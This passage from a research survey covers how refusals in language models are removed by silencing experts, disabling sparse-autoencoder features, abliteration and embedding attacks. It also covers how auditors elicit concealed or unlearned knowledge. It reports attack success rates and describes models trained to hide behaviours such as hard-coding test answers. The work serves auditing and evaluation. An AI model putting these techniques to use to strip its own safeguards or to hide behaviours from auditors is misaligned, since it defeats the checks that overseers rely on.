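| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.9% | 67.2% | 11.4% | 3.1% | 43.8% | −5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11.9% | 83.1% | 47.7% | 34.7% | 26.3% | −8.8 |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 9.4% | 70.3% | 8.7% | 11.6% | 15.9% | +4.3 |
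| Phi-3.5-MoE | 1.3% | 29.4% | 13.5% | 3.4% | 9.4% | −5.1 |
| Mean of all eight | 7.3% | 70.4% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 27.5% | −3.0 |

The random control shows that the choice of experts matters, but much of the success comes from adjusting the number of silenced experts for each prompt. A prompt might get a harmful answer with 10% of the experts silenced, a safe one with 15% and nonsense with 20%, so no single setting works for every prompt. Silencing the top 40% at once lowered the mean success rate to 24.8%, partly because some models became incoherent.

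The average ability score can also hide damage. GPT-OSS-20B's average fell by only half a point, but its accuracy fell by 17 points on a science test and rose by 20 on a test of simple inference.

*RASET* (2026), which fine-tunes selected experts instead of silencing them, reached 20.5% attack success when it chose the experts whose removal most disrupted refusals, and 43.0% when it chose experts by gradients. The paper attributes the lower result to the first method also picking experts that the model needs for fluent text or for the stock wording of a refusal.

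### Features from sparse autoencoders

Neurons, heads and experts are parts that the architecture provides. A sparse autoencoder learns its own. It turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h)$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the features' directions $d_j$ with some error $\epsilon$:

$$h = \sum_j z_j d_j + \epsilon.$$

The autoencoder in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) represents each 2,048-entry activation with 50 of 32,768 possible features.

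Researchers often disable a set $S$ of features by setting their strengths to zero and passing on the rebuilt activation, as *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes. The result is

$$h' = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j - \epsilon,$$

so the model loses the error term as well as the features. A control that disables random features loses the same $\epsilon$ and shows how much that matters.

Switching off a feature can be more selective than directional ablation. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions $d_j$ must overlap, and an activation can have a component along $d_j$ even when feature $j$ is inactive. Directional ablation removes that component, while switching off the inactive feature leaves the activation unchanged.

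Khindkar and Povarova found such selectivity in Gemma-2-9B. Disabling the 250 features most closely tied to harmful content cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 55%, as measured by refusal phrases, but left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Disabling the features tied to those questions removed most refusals of them by the same measure, but left refusals of harmful prompts at 95%. The model still answered all the ordinary questions, and disabling random features had no effect. However, the samples were small, and compliance with harmful requests rose by only 0.85 on a scale of 0 to 5. The 250 features are also a fairly large set, since only about 91 features are active at a typical token.

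The effect also depended on the layer. Disabling the harmful-content features at layer 9 hardly changed compliance with harmful requests. Disabling them at layer 31 raised compliance with both kinds of prompt, perhaps because features so late in the network deal with the wording of refusals in general.

Researchers usually label a feature by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) warns that these labels can fail to predict the effect of changing the feature's strength. The paper instead took its candidates from the features active during one refusal, which left fewer than 100. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise used a single refused hacking request to choose one feature in each of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B.

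Features chosen this way may have more to do with apologising than with whether the model refuses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that the refusal direction in one small model broke down into several features related to the style of refusals. Only one of them accounted for the causal effect, and it promoted the refusal's opening word, "As" or its Chinese equivalent.

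Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. This comparison can't separate refusal from harmfulness, because all the refused prompts were harmful and all the answered ones harmless. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) doesn't rely on these labels and instead searches Gemma and Llama for features whose suppression makes the model comply. This takes more computation, but it selects features by their effect on refusal.

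### Single parts and whole directions

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) compared the two approaches in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE. Subtracting a whole layer's difference-in-means vector gave attack success rates of 65–95%. The team then sent every token through one expert at a time and computed the same kind of vector from that expert's output. The best single-expert vector recovered 78% of the full effect on average when it could come from any layer, but 54% when it had to come from the same place as the full vector. The full vector also includes contributions from attention and earlier layers, which would explain the gap.

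Even the 78% figure doesn't show that one expert produces refusal, because all experts in a layer read the same residual stream, and an expert's output can carry a refusal signal that earlier layers computed. Marbut and colleagues also found that the experts used more often for harmful prompts did not reliably indicate which vectors would steer well.

Their GPT-OSS-20B result is evidence against Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that no single direction removes refusal in that model. Ablation stops at zero, but subtracting a vector can push an activation well past it, so subtraction may remove refusal even when ablation doesn't.

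Comparison with harmless text seems to matter more for precision than the size of the edit, so disabling small parts is not necessarily more precise than editing a whole direction. Arditi and colleagues removed one output direction from each matrix, while Wei's team removed up to 100. When Wei's team removed only the direction most important for refusals, accuracy fell to 0.38, about the level of guessing. They had chosen that direction from refusals alone, so it probably carried much that the model needs for any text. Arditi and colleagues first subtracted the average for harmless text.

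Neuron removal was nearly as reliable as refusal cones in the comparison by Dubey and colleagues, though the cutoff for choosing neurons has to be set carefully. When Wu's team lowered it from three standard deviations to two, attack success on Gemma-2B rose from 41.2% to 65.2%, but the Llama-based model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stopped giving proper replies.

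## Eliciting knowledge that a model conceals or was trained to forget

Because a model that stops refusing may still give false answers, researchers test elicitation on cases where they already know the right answers. Some train a secret into a model themselves. Others study facts that a developer trained a model to suppress, or material that unlearning was supposed to remove.

### Models trained to keep a secret

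In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. They taught one version of Gemma 2 9B a secret word, such as "gold", through 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it. Another 150 examples show the assistant declining to reveal the word. They trained a second version of Gemma on 500 replies that all suit a user of the same gender, and on examples in which the assistant denies knowing the user's gender. They also trained the much larger Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions encoded in its prompt without revealing them.

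On tasks that depend on the secret, these models did about as well as the original models did when told the secret. The team mixed ten times as much unrelated chat data into the training. In an earlier draft, the two Gemma models were trained without this chat data, and the narrow training biased their activations towards the secret, which made the secret word unrealistically easy to read from them.

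The simplest way to read a secret from the activations is the logit lens. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last one and applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream there:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_i^{(l)})\big).$$

The tokens with the highest probabilities may include a word that later layers suppress. A variant skips the normalisation and the unembedding and instead lists the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to $x_i^{(l)}$.

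The team also used sparse autoencoders. Many of an autoencoder's features are active on almost any text, so the team ranked each feature $f$ by its average activation $\bar{a}_f$ on the chosen tokens and by how rarely it is active in general:

$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $d_f$ is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on half of all tokens, with an average activation of 4, scores 2.8. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand, with an average of only 1, scores 6.9.

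A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one prompt, the reply and the output of one tool. When the prompt asked for a hint, the auditor identified the secret word 42.1% of the time from the reply alone and 84.0% of the time with the logit lens. Using the same readout from the original Gemma lowered the auditor's success to 19.4%, so the useful information came from training the model on the secret. For the user's gender, which random guessing gets right 50% of the time, written descriptions of autoencoder features raised success from 51.8% to 85.4%.

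Directly demanding the secret gave very different results. The table shows the auditor's success in percent. For the encoded instruction, the figure is a similarity score for the best of five guesses.

| What the auditor received besides the prompt and reply | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit-lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
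| Tokens most similar to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| A reply whose opening the team wrote | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| A user's turn written by the model | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The last two methods need no access to activations. In the first, called prefilling, the model continues a reply that already begins to reveal the secret. In the second, it writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. Both were better than every internal readout at revealing the instruction and the gender.

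Neither worked well on the secret word, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that particular English token. Asking for the word in another language helped. The internal readouts failed because they can only find knowledge that the model is using on the given prompt, and a model can refuse a direct demand without representing the word in its activations.

Adding random noise to the activations improved the auditor's success by less than 7 percentage points on any secret. Dubey and colleagues got far better results against refusals by adding noise to the embeddings, but they allowed at least 20 tries per prompt and counted the best one.

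Later work builds on these models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses all three secrets to test language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trains new models to keep a secret word, some of which give harmless hints while others mostly refuse. It points out that silence doesn't mean the word is absent from the activations.

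The strong results for prompting make it harder to show that internal methods add anything. *Pando* (2026) shows mathematically that if a model's own explanations describe its hidden rule well enough, an internal tool can add little. A fair test therefore compares a tool with the best available prompts, not with a single plain question. Model size may also matter. *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that when a prompt asks a model to conceal knowledge, classifiers consistently detect the concealment in models of around 8 billion parameters, but detection is difficult above 70 billion.

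### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

An auditor usually doesn't know what kind of secret to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this harder task with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate cleaned-up replies or by adding a penalty for confessing. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two methods at each stage gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

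The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it ended each investigation with ten predictions. An investigation counted as a success if any prediction described the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools were all black-box. They had the model continue raw text without a chat template (58.0%), write the user's turns (53.2%) or continue a prefilled reply (51.6%). For these tools, another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques gave only 34.5–35.0%, so the gain came from the number and variety of the inputs. The logit lens, autoencoder and oracle tools always used the same 50 prompts, so the comparison partly reflects how much help the agent had in using each tool.

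Internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had no penalty for confessing. On the models trained with the penalty, they lowered success by 3 to 4 points. Steering towards honesty did worst, at 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. Confessions obtained by steering therefore need to be checked.

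Accurate evidence did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed the agent features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. With another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, autoencoder features raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, while varied prefills raised it to 15 in 16.

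Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent on versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They also trained versions of Qwen 3 14B and confirmed that these show the behaviours and rarely confess, but their ranking of tools is based on the Llama versions.

### Facts that Qwen3 suppresses

Implanted secrets may differ from the concealment that ordinary training produces. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used models that their developer had trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they know at least some of the facts.

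The team generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten for tuning and 90 for testing. To get reference facts, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, split them into single claims, dropped claims that appeared fewer than three times and had another model check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts.

They then drew ten replies per question from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. A fact counted as stated if more of the ten replies gave it than contradicted it. The table shows the percentages of facts stated and contradicted.

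| Method | 32B, stated | 32B, contradicted | 8B, stated | 8B, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| System prompt asking for honesty | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Prefilled reply | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Model writes the user's turn | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Raw text without a chat template | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| 16 earlier questions and answers | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
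| Fine-tuning for honesty | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| Steering towards honesty | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Abliteration | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |

The steering vector came from the difference in activations between statements that followed an instruction to be accurate and statements that followed an instruction to be false. On the 32B model, steering, abliteration, the raw-text method and the 16 examples scored within one point of each other, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points. On the 8B model, fine-tuning for honesty was clearly best, followed by raw text. The raw text contains an evasive answer from a censored AI, then a request for the answer that an unbiased AI would give.

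Some methods seem to work by weakening the censorship more than by encouraging honesty. The 16 examples came from a test of truthfulness, but random chat exchanges also improved the answers noticeably, as did fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. The gain from abliteration could therefore come partly from fine-tuning, because the team used public abliterated models whose maker had lightly fine-tuned them afterwards to repair damage.

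### Why the choice of questions matters for abliteration

To select questions, the team scored each of Qwen3-32B's replies 0 if it was false, 50 if it was a refusal and 100 if it was correct, then took the 100 questions with the lowest average scores. This tends to exclude questions that the model always refuses, which average 50. It keeps a question that the model answers falsely four times and correctly once, which averages 20.

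As a result, Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time on the test questions before any intervention, so abliteration had few refusals to remove. Casademunt and colleagues expect that abliteration would easily rank first on questions the model always refuses and would largely remove the censorship, but they did not test this. Abliteration's ranking therefore applies only to questions that the model tends to answer falsely.

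Removing refusals may not be enough for such questions. In the 8B model, abliteration cut refusals from 17.6% of replies to 0.6%, but the share of replies with at least one contradicted fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. Many of the former refusals probably became false answers. The model still stated more of the reference facts across ten replies than before, so an auditor would gain information but have to separate it from more falsehoods.

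Having the model write the user's turn was the best method on Cywiński and colleagues' implanted secrets, but here it was worse than using no elicitation method. The 8B model usually stopped after a few words. The 32B model often went on to write an assistant's reply, which was almost always censored. A method's success on implanted secrets is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on censorship from a model's original training.

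The team also looked for useful sparse autoencoder features, but most of those they found reflected the words in the text. Asking a model to check its own answers worked much better. When Qwen3-32B had to judge its replies as if another model had written them, it told true from false with a balanced accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1-mini and 71.3% for a linear classifier on Qwen3-32B's activations. For the 8B model, self-checking reached 83.2%, GPT-4.1-mini 96.3% and the linear classifier 82.7%. The 32B and 8B models can therefore often recognise falsehoods in their own replies.

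### Embedding attacks on unlearned models

Schwinn and colleagues also used their embedding-space attack to test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They first attacked a version of Llama-2-7B that its makers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and chose target openings that don't give the answers away.

The original model answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered two of the questions (3.6%) correctly. The best attack used one perturbation for all the questions and also decoded text from intermediate layers, which raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%. When the team decoded text only from the final layer, the best result was 25.5%. Appending 20 vectors instead of one or five lowered success, probably because the larger attack overfitted its target opening.

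As in the looser scoring of their refusal tests, a success at any point in the attack counts, whereas the original model had one try. If a model guesses correctly with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one correct answer in $m$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

If each reply has a probability $p = 0.01$ of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in $m = 100$ independent replies is 63%. Schwinn and colleagues found that drawing 100 varied replies per question, without attacking the embeddings, gave a score of 27.8%. Combining this sampling with the embedding attack gave 38.2%, more than the original model's score. Most of the recovery therefore needed only repeated sampling, and some of it may be guesswork. Giving a model that had never seen the books the same number of tries would show how much guessing contributes.

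The second test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The team trained Llama 2 on this material and then had it unlearn 1%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers' word overlap with the correct ones was 0.26 to 0.28 with ordinary prompts and 0.49 to 0.54 under attack. Perturbations optimised on a quarter of the questions to produce only the phrase "Sure, the answer is" still reached 0.52 on the rest. They contained no answers to those remaining questions, and the invented authors exist only in the benchmark, so the model must have retained some of what it had learned. However, the score counts all shared words, including ordinary ones.

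Steering can also recover unlearned material. *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024) succeeded with broad subjects such as Harry Potter, where a steering vector can draw on many linked facts, but did worse on narrow ones. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovers information from unlearned Qwen and Gemma models using a vector computed from data about other authors rather than the forgotten facts. Its results are for the best steering strength, which an auditor would have to find.

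### Eight unlearning methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions during each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They tested each model against five prompt attacks and six attacks on its internals. The internal attacks were perturbing embeddings, perturbing activations at layer 5, removing low-importance weights and three kinds of fine-tuning.

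To rank the methods, they combined the loss of hazardous biology knowledge with any loss of general ability. If $B$ is accuracy on the biology questions and $U$ is a measure of general ability, the unlearning score of a model $M'$ made from $M$ is

$$S(M') = \frac{\big[B(M) - B(M')\big] - \big[U(M) - U(M')\big]}{B(M) - 0.25}.$$

The original model scores 0, and a score of 1 means that biology accuracy has fallen to chance (0.25) with no loss of general ability, $U$. Half of $U$ comes from a conversation test and half from two sets of exam-style questions. Representation rerouting lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ by 0.01, so its score is $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96$.

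The table gives biology accuracy in percent for the highest-scoring version of each method.

| Method | What training does | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best internal attack | Conversation (0–1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Makes hazardous text improbable while keeping other text probable | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
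| RMU | Perturbs activations on hazardous text | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU with adversarial training | Does the same under attack | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble noise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | Teaches the model to imitate ignorance | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns activations on hazardous text at right angles to their old direction | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
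| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes directions that matter for hazardous text | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Prompting never raised an unlearned model's biology accuracy above 39%. The best attack on the models' internals raised it to at least 57% for seven of the eight unlearning methods, and for one of them, ELM, to slightly above the original accuracy. The exception was TAR, whose model could barely hold a conversation. The model trained with gradient difference was almost as badly damaged, but its accuracy returned to 67%, so incoherent text does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge.

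The unlearning score also did not predict resistance to attack. ELM and representation rerouting scored highest beforehand, but RMU kept more of the biology knowledge hidden under attack than either.

### Perturbing activations compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning was the strongest form of attack in Che and colleagues' experiments. They used two kinds, one that updates all the weights and one that trains small added matrices. The better of the two matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models, and matched or beat a private prompt attack by the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of 65. An auditor can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt could draw out, but it is not a guaranteed upper limit, since the private attack did better on five models.

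Perturbed embeddings and activations recovered less, but their success correlated with that of the five prompt attacks. The private attack's success correlated most clearly with that of removing low-importance weights and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text. Fine-tuning therefore indicates how bad the worst case might be, while milder attacks help show which models are more vulnerable.

With four attacks as predictors, using some internal attacks rather than only prompt attacks raised the correlation with the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83, but did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack. Success on these biology questions did not reliably predict results on a different biology test from the Institute, so the method works better across attacks than across subjects. The 65 models are also not fully independent, since 64 of them came from eight training runs.

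In a statistical analysis of all the attacks, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success, so most of the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses. The strongest pattern separated fine-tuning on biology from the other attacks, which fits its greater success.

*REBEL* (2026) compares two unlearning methods that scored similarly on standard measures of forgetting and regained the knowledge at similar rates under fine-tuning. An attack that repeatedly adapted its prompts succeeded 60% of the time against one method and 33% against the other. On TOFU the order was reversed, with 36% and 60%. These are only two comparisons, but they show that models can respond similarly to fine-tuning and still differ in how much knowledge a prompt can extract.

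Prompts may also fail to recover knowledge that fine-tuning restores almost completely. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to zero. Further training raised it to 78.2%, but jailbreaks, other prompts and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to restore it. The paper concludes that only changes to the weights can recover the knowledge. However, it did not test steering, which *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* used to recover knowledge from other models.

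### Knowledge, guesses and new learning

A correct answer shows that a model had the knowledge only if guessing and the intervention itself are unlikely to have produced it. Multiple-choice questions make guessing easy to estimate. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is $a = k + \tfrac14(1-k)$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

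For representation rerouting, a score of 26% before the attack means that the model showed knowledge of about 1% of the answers. The best prompt attack raised this share to 4% and the best internal attack raised it to 55%, compared with 60% for the original model. These figures are rough because real models can rule out some options, but chance can't explain a rise in score from 26% to 66%.

It is harder to rule out that fine-tuning supplied the answers. Che and colleagues' strongest evidence against this is that a single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. This result is a better measure of how little training was needed than the 16-step limit mentioned earlier, because the paper also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps.

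The best internal attack raised the original model's accuracy by only one point, from 70% to 71%, although the best prompt attack raised it by five. If the biology papers had taught many new answers, the original model should have gained more from them. This is only indirect evidence that they did not, because the original model may already have known whatever the papers could teach.

A direct test of whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge would give the same further training to a model that never had it. *UNO* (2025) does this with image generators, comparing each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. After both were briefly trained on those images, unlearned generators of handwritten digits produced fewer of them than the retrained model did, so their recovery was no evidence of leftover knowledge. Unlearned generators of faces produced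 more than the retrained model. Retraining a language model from scratch takes far more compute, which makes this control impractical for most of the models discussed here.

Training the model on some of the forgotten material and testing it on the rest takes fewer resources. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measures recovery by accuracy on held-out questions. If the questions are about unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, learning some of the answers shouldn't teach the model the others. Improvement on the held-out questions therefore suggests that the model still had the knowledge before this training.

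None of the methods in the Qwen3 study used material on the censored topics. An honesty vector or a set of general questions can't supply the names and dates in the reference facts, yet fine-tuning for honesty raised the share of those facts that the 8B model stated from 26.5% to 73.2%. The remaining facts are harder to interpret because GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reference list, and the smaller model may never have learned some of them.

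Attempts to recover knowledge may also fail only because the model is generally damaged, as with TAR. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the biology and cybersecurity they had been trained to forget. Two versions that had kept their general behaviour regained 27 and 30 percentage points, while those whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little.

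## What refusal removal costs in ability and other behaviour

A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses, not how well it answers. Removing refusals can also damage unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. The edited model may attempt tasks it used to refuse but do them badly, or its judgement may shift in ways that ability tests don't measure.

### Ordinary tasks

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that their weight edit had minimal effect on other capabilities. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where scores fell by 1 to 5.4 percentage points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics chat models learn to refuse.

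Later tests found larger losses in some models. In December 2025 Young compared an abliteration tool that searches through 50 trial edits with two tools that each make a single edit using default settings. The table shows the percentage of grade-school maths problems solved on the GSM8K benchmark.

| Model | Unedited | Automated search | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
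| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

Each score has a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points, so Yi's small gain with tool A could be chance, but its 18.8-point loss with the automated search is too large to be chance. On tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning, no tool lowered the average score by more than 0.8 points. Maths may be more sensitive because one wrong step can ruin a whole solution.

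Young suggests that the parts of the network used for maths may overlap with those used for refusal. The two single-pass tools left Yi's maths ability intact, which is evidence against an unavoidable overlap, but only if they removed as much refusal as the automated search did. The main comparison gives refusal rates only for the automated search, so it can't be used to check this.

In the November 2026 comparison of older and newer models, Young used five tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and programming. Across the 42 main edited models, the mean score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. A few individual losses were much larger. For example, ARA lowered OLMo-2-32B's score on one programming test by 13.2 points. After editing, 41 of the 42 models refused significantly fewer harmless prompts.

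### Why the first token misses the damage

The worst loss came from an additional edit, the version of MPOA that corrects for output normalisation, which lowered Gemma-4-31B's mean score by 21.4 points. The model lost 53.0 points on one programming test, 33.6 on the other, 10.4 on instruction following and 9.7 on knowledge and reasoning. These figures imply that its maths score hardly changed, whereas in Yi maths declined the most.

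The correction may do damage because it has to compensate for the normalisation gains, many of which are close to zero. Compensating for a tiny gain can require a large change to the corresponding entry of the layer's output. Young's formula limits such changes but does not rule them out.

The damaged model had still passed Young's check for side effects, which capped the KL divergence only for the first token of each reply. For a reply of $T$ tokens, the divergence between the original model $p$ and the edited model $q$ is a sum over all positions:

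$$D(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The cap limits only the term for $t = 1$. Suppose an edit gives each token of a program a 0.5% chance of introducing a fatal mistake. The first token is then fine 99.5% of the time, but a 200-token program works only $0.995^{200} \approx 37\%$ of the time.

Young also measured the divergence on everyday instructions, so the check could easily miss damage specific to programming. The search kept the trial with the fewest refusals under the cap, so it did not select against damage that the check did not measure.

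Across 56 edited models, first-token divergence had almost no correlation with the change in ability (−0.03). Young also took the original models' full replies to 350 harmless prompts and measured how much less probable they were under each edited model, averaged over all tokens. This measure correlated more strongly with the change in ability (−0.48), but is still far from a reliable substitute for testing ability directly.

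The 2025 results also show that a model with low first-token divergence can lose more ability than one with high divergence. With the automated search, DeepSeek-7B had a divergence of 0.043 and lost 4.5 points on maths, while Mistral-7B had a divergence of 0.317 and lost 0.2 points.

### Answers to questions that a model used to refuse

The benchmarks above contain questions that the unedited models already answer. The quality of answers to requests those models refuse is harder to measure, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and the unedited model gives no answer to compare with.

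Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}.$$

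Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse the topic, and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. $A_{\text{jail}}$ excludes refused questions so that the tax measures lost ability separately from willingness to answer. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%, however many questions the model still refuses.

The team also reworded maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse 92.8% of them. Odd wording could itself make a problem harder, so they kept only problems that the model solved when the same story was about things like unicorns.

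Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks with similar success at getting answers reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Methods in which another language model rewrites the prompt until it works reduced maths accuracy by up to 92% relative to the original. Filling the prompt with many examples of an assistant complying reduced it very little. Learning to refuse had therefore left most of the ability in place, and the losses came mainly from the attacks. They tested prompt attacks and fine-tuning, not abliteration, so the 92% is not an estimate of abliteration's effect. Abliteration edits the weights and leaves the question's wording unchanged, which removes one likely source of the loss.

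In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) tested removing refusal directions on defensive security work, which models sometimes refuse because it resembles misuse. They gave 30 authorised tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse to three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table shows average results on a scale from 0 to 1. The three removals changed the models' activations, not their weights.

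| Condition | Security score | Security refusals | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the security score only from 0.46 to 0.50. A rough calculation suggests why the security gain was so small. If a refused task scores zero, the unedited models, which attempted 83% of the tasks, averaged $0.46 / 0.83 \approx 0.55$ on those they attempted. Attempting another 6% of the tasks equally well would add 0.03, close to the observed 0.04. Removing every refusal would bring the score to only about 0.55, so lack of skill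 limited these models far more than refusal did.

The small gain may not be real, since the same intervention lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12 in a pilot with 26 prompts. Fine-tuning helped much more because it taught the models the tasks, though the scoring rules may also have rewarded answers in the expected form. On four repair tasks scored by running the code, the pass rate rose from one in four to two in four.

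Unsafe compliance rose from 3 to 14 of 30 replies, which is a large increase but a small sample of ten requests to each of three models. The scoring rule looked for step-by-step language without a refusal, so it can also count useless instructions. Random removal produced no such rise, so general disruption is an unlikely cause. Removing four directions didn't produce one either, though it improved the security score as much as removing one did. Three repeated runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same contrast, with unsafe compliance of 0.53 after removing one direction and 0.03 after removing four.

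### Decisions that involve no refusal

Ability tests also reveal little about how a model leans when the evidence is unclear. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) studied this with 21,600 decisions about shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and public abliterated versions of both read the same analysts' briefs and debate about each share. Each model then played a fund's research director and had to bet on whether the price would rise or fall over the coming weeks, state its confidence and name a weakness in its decision.

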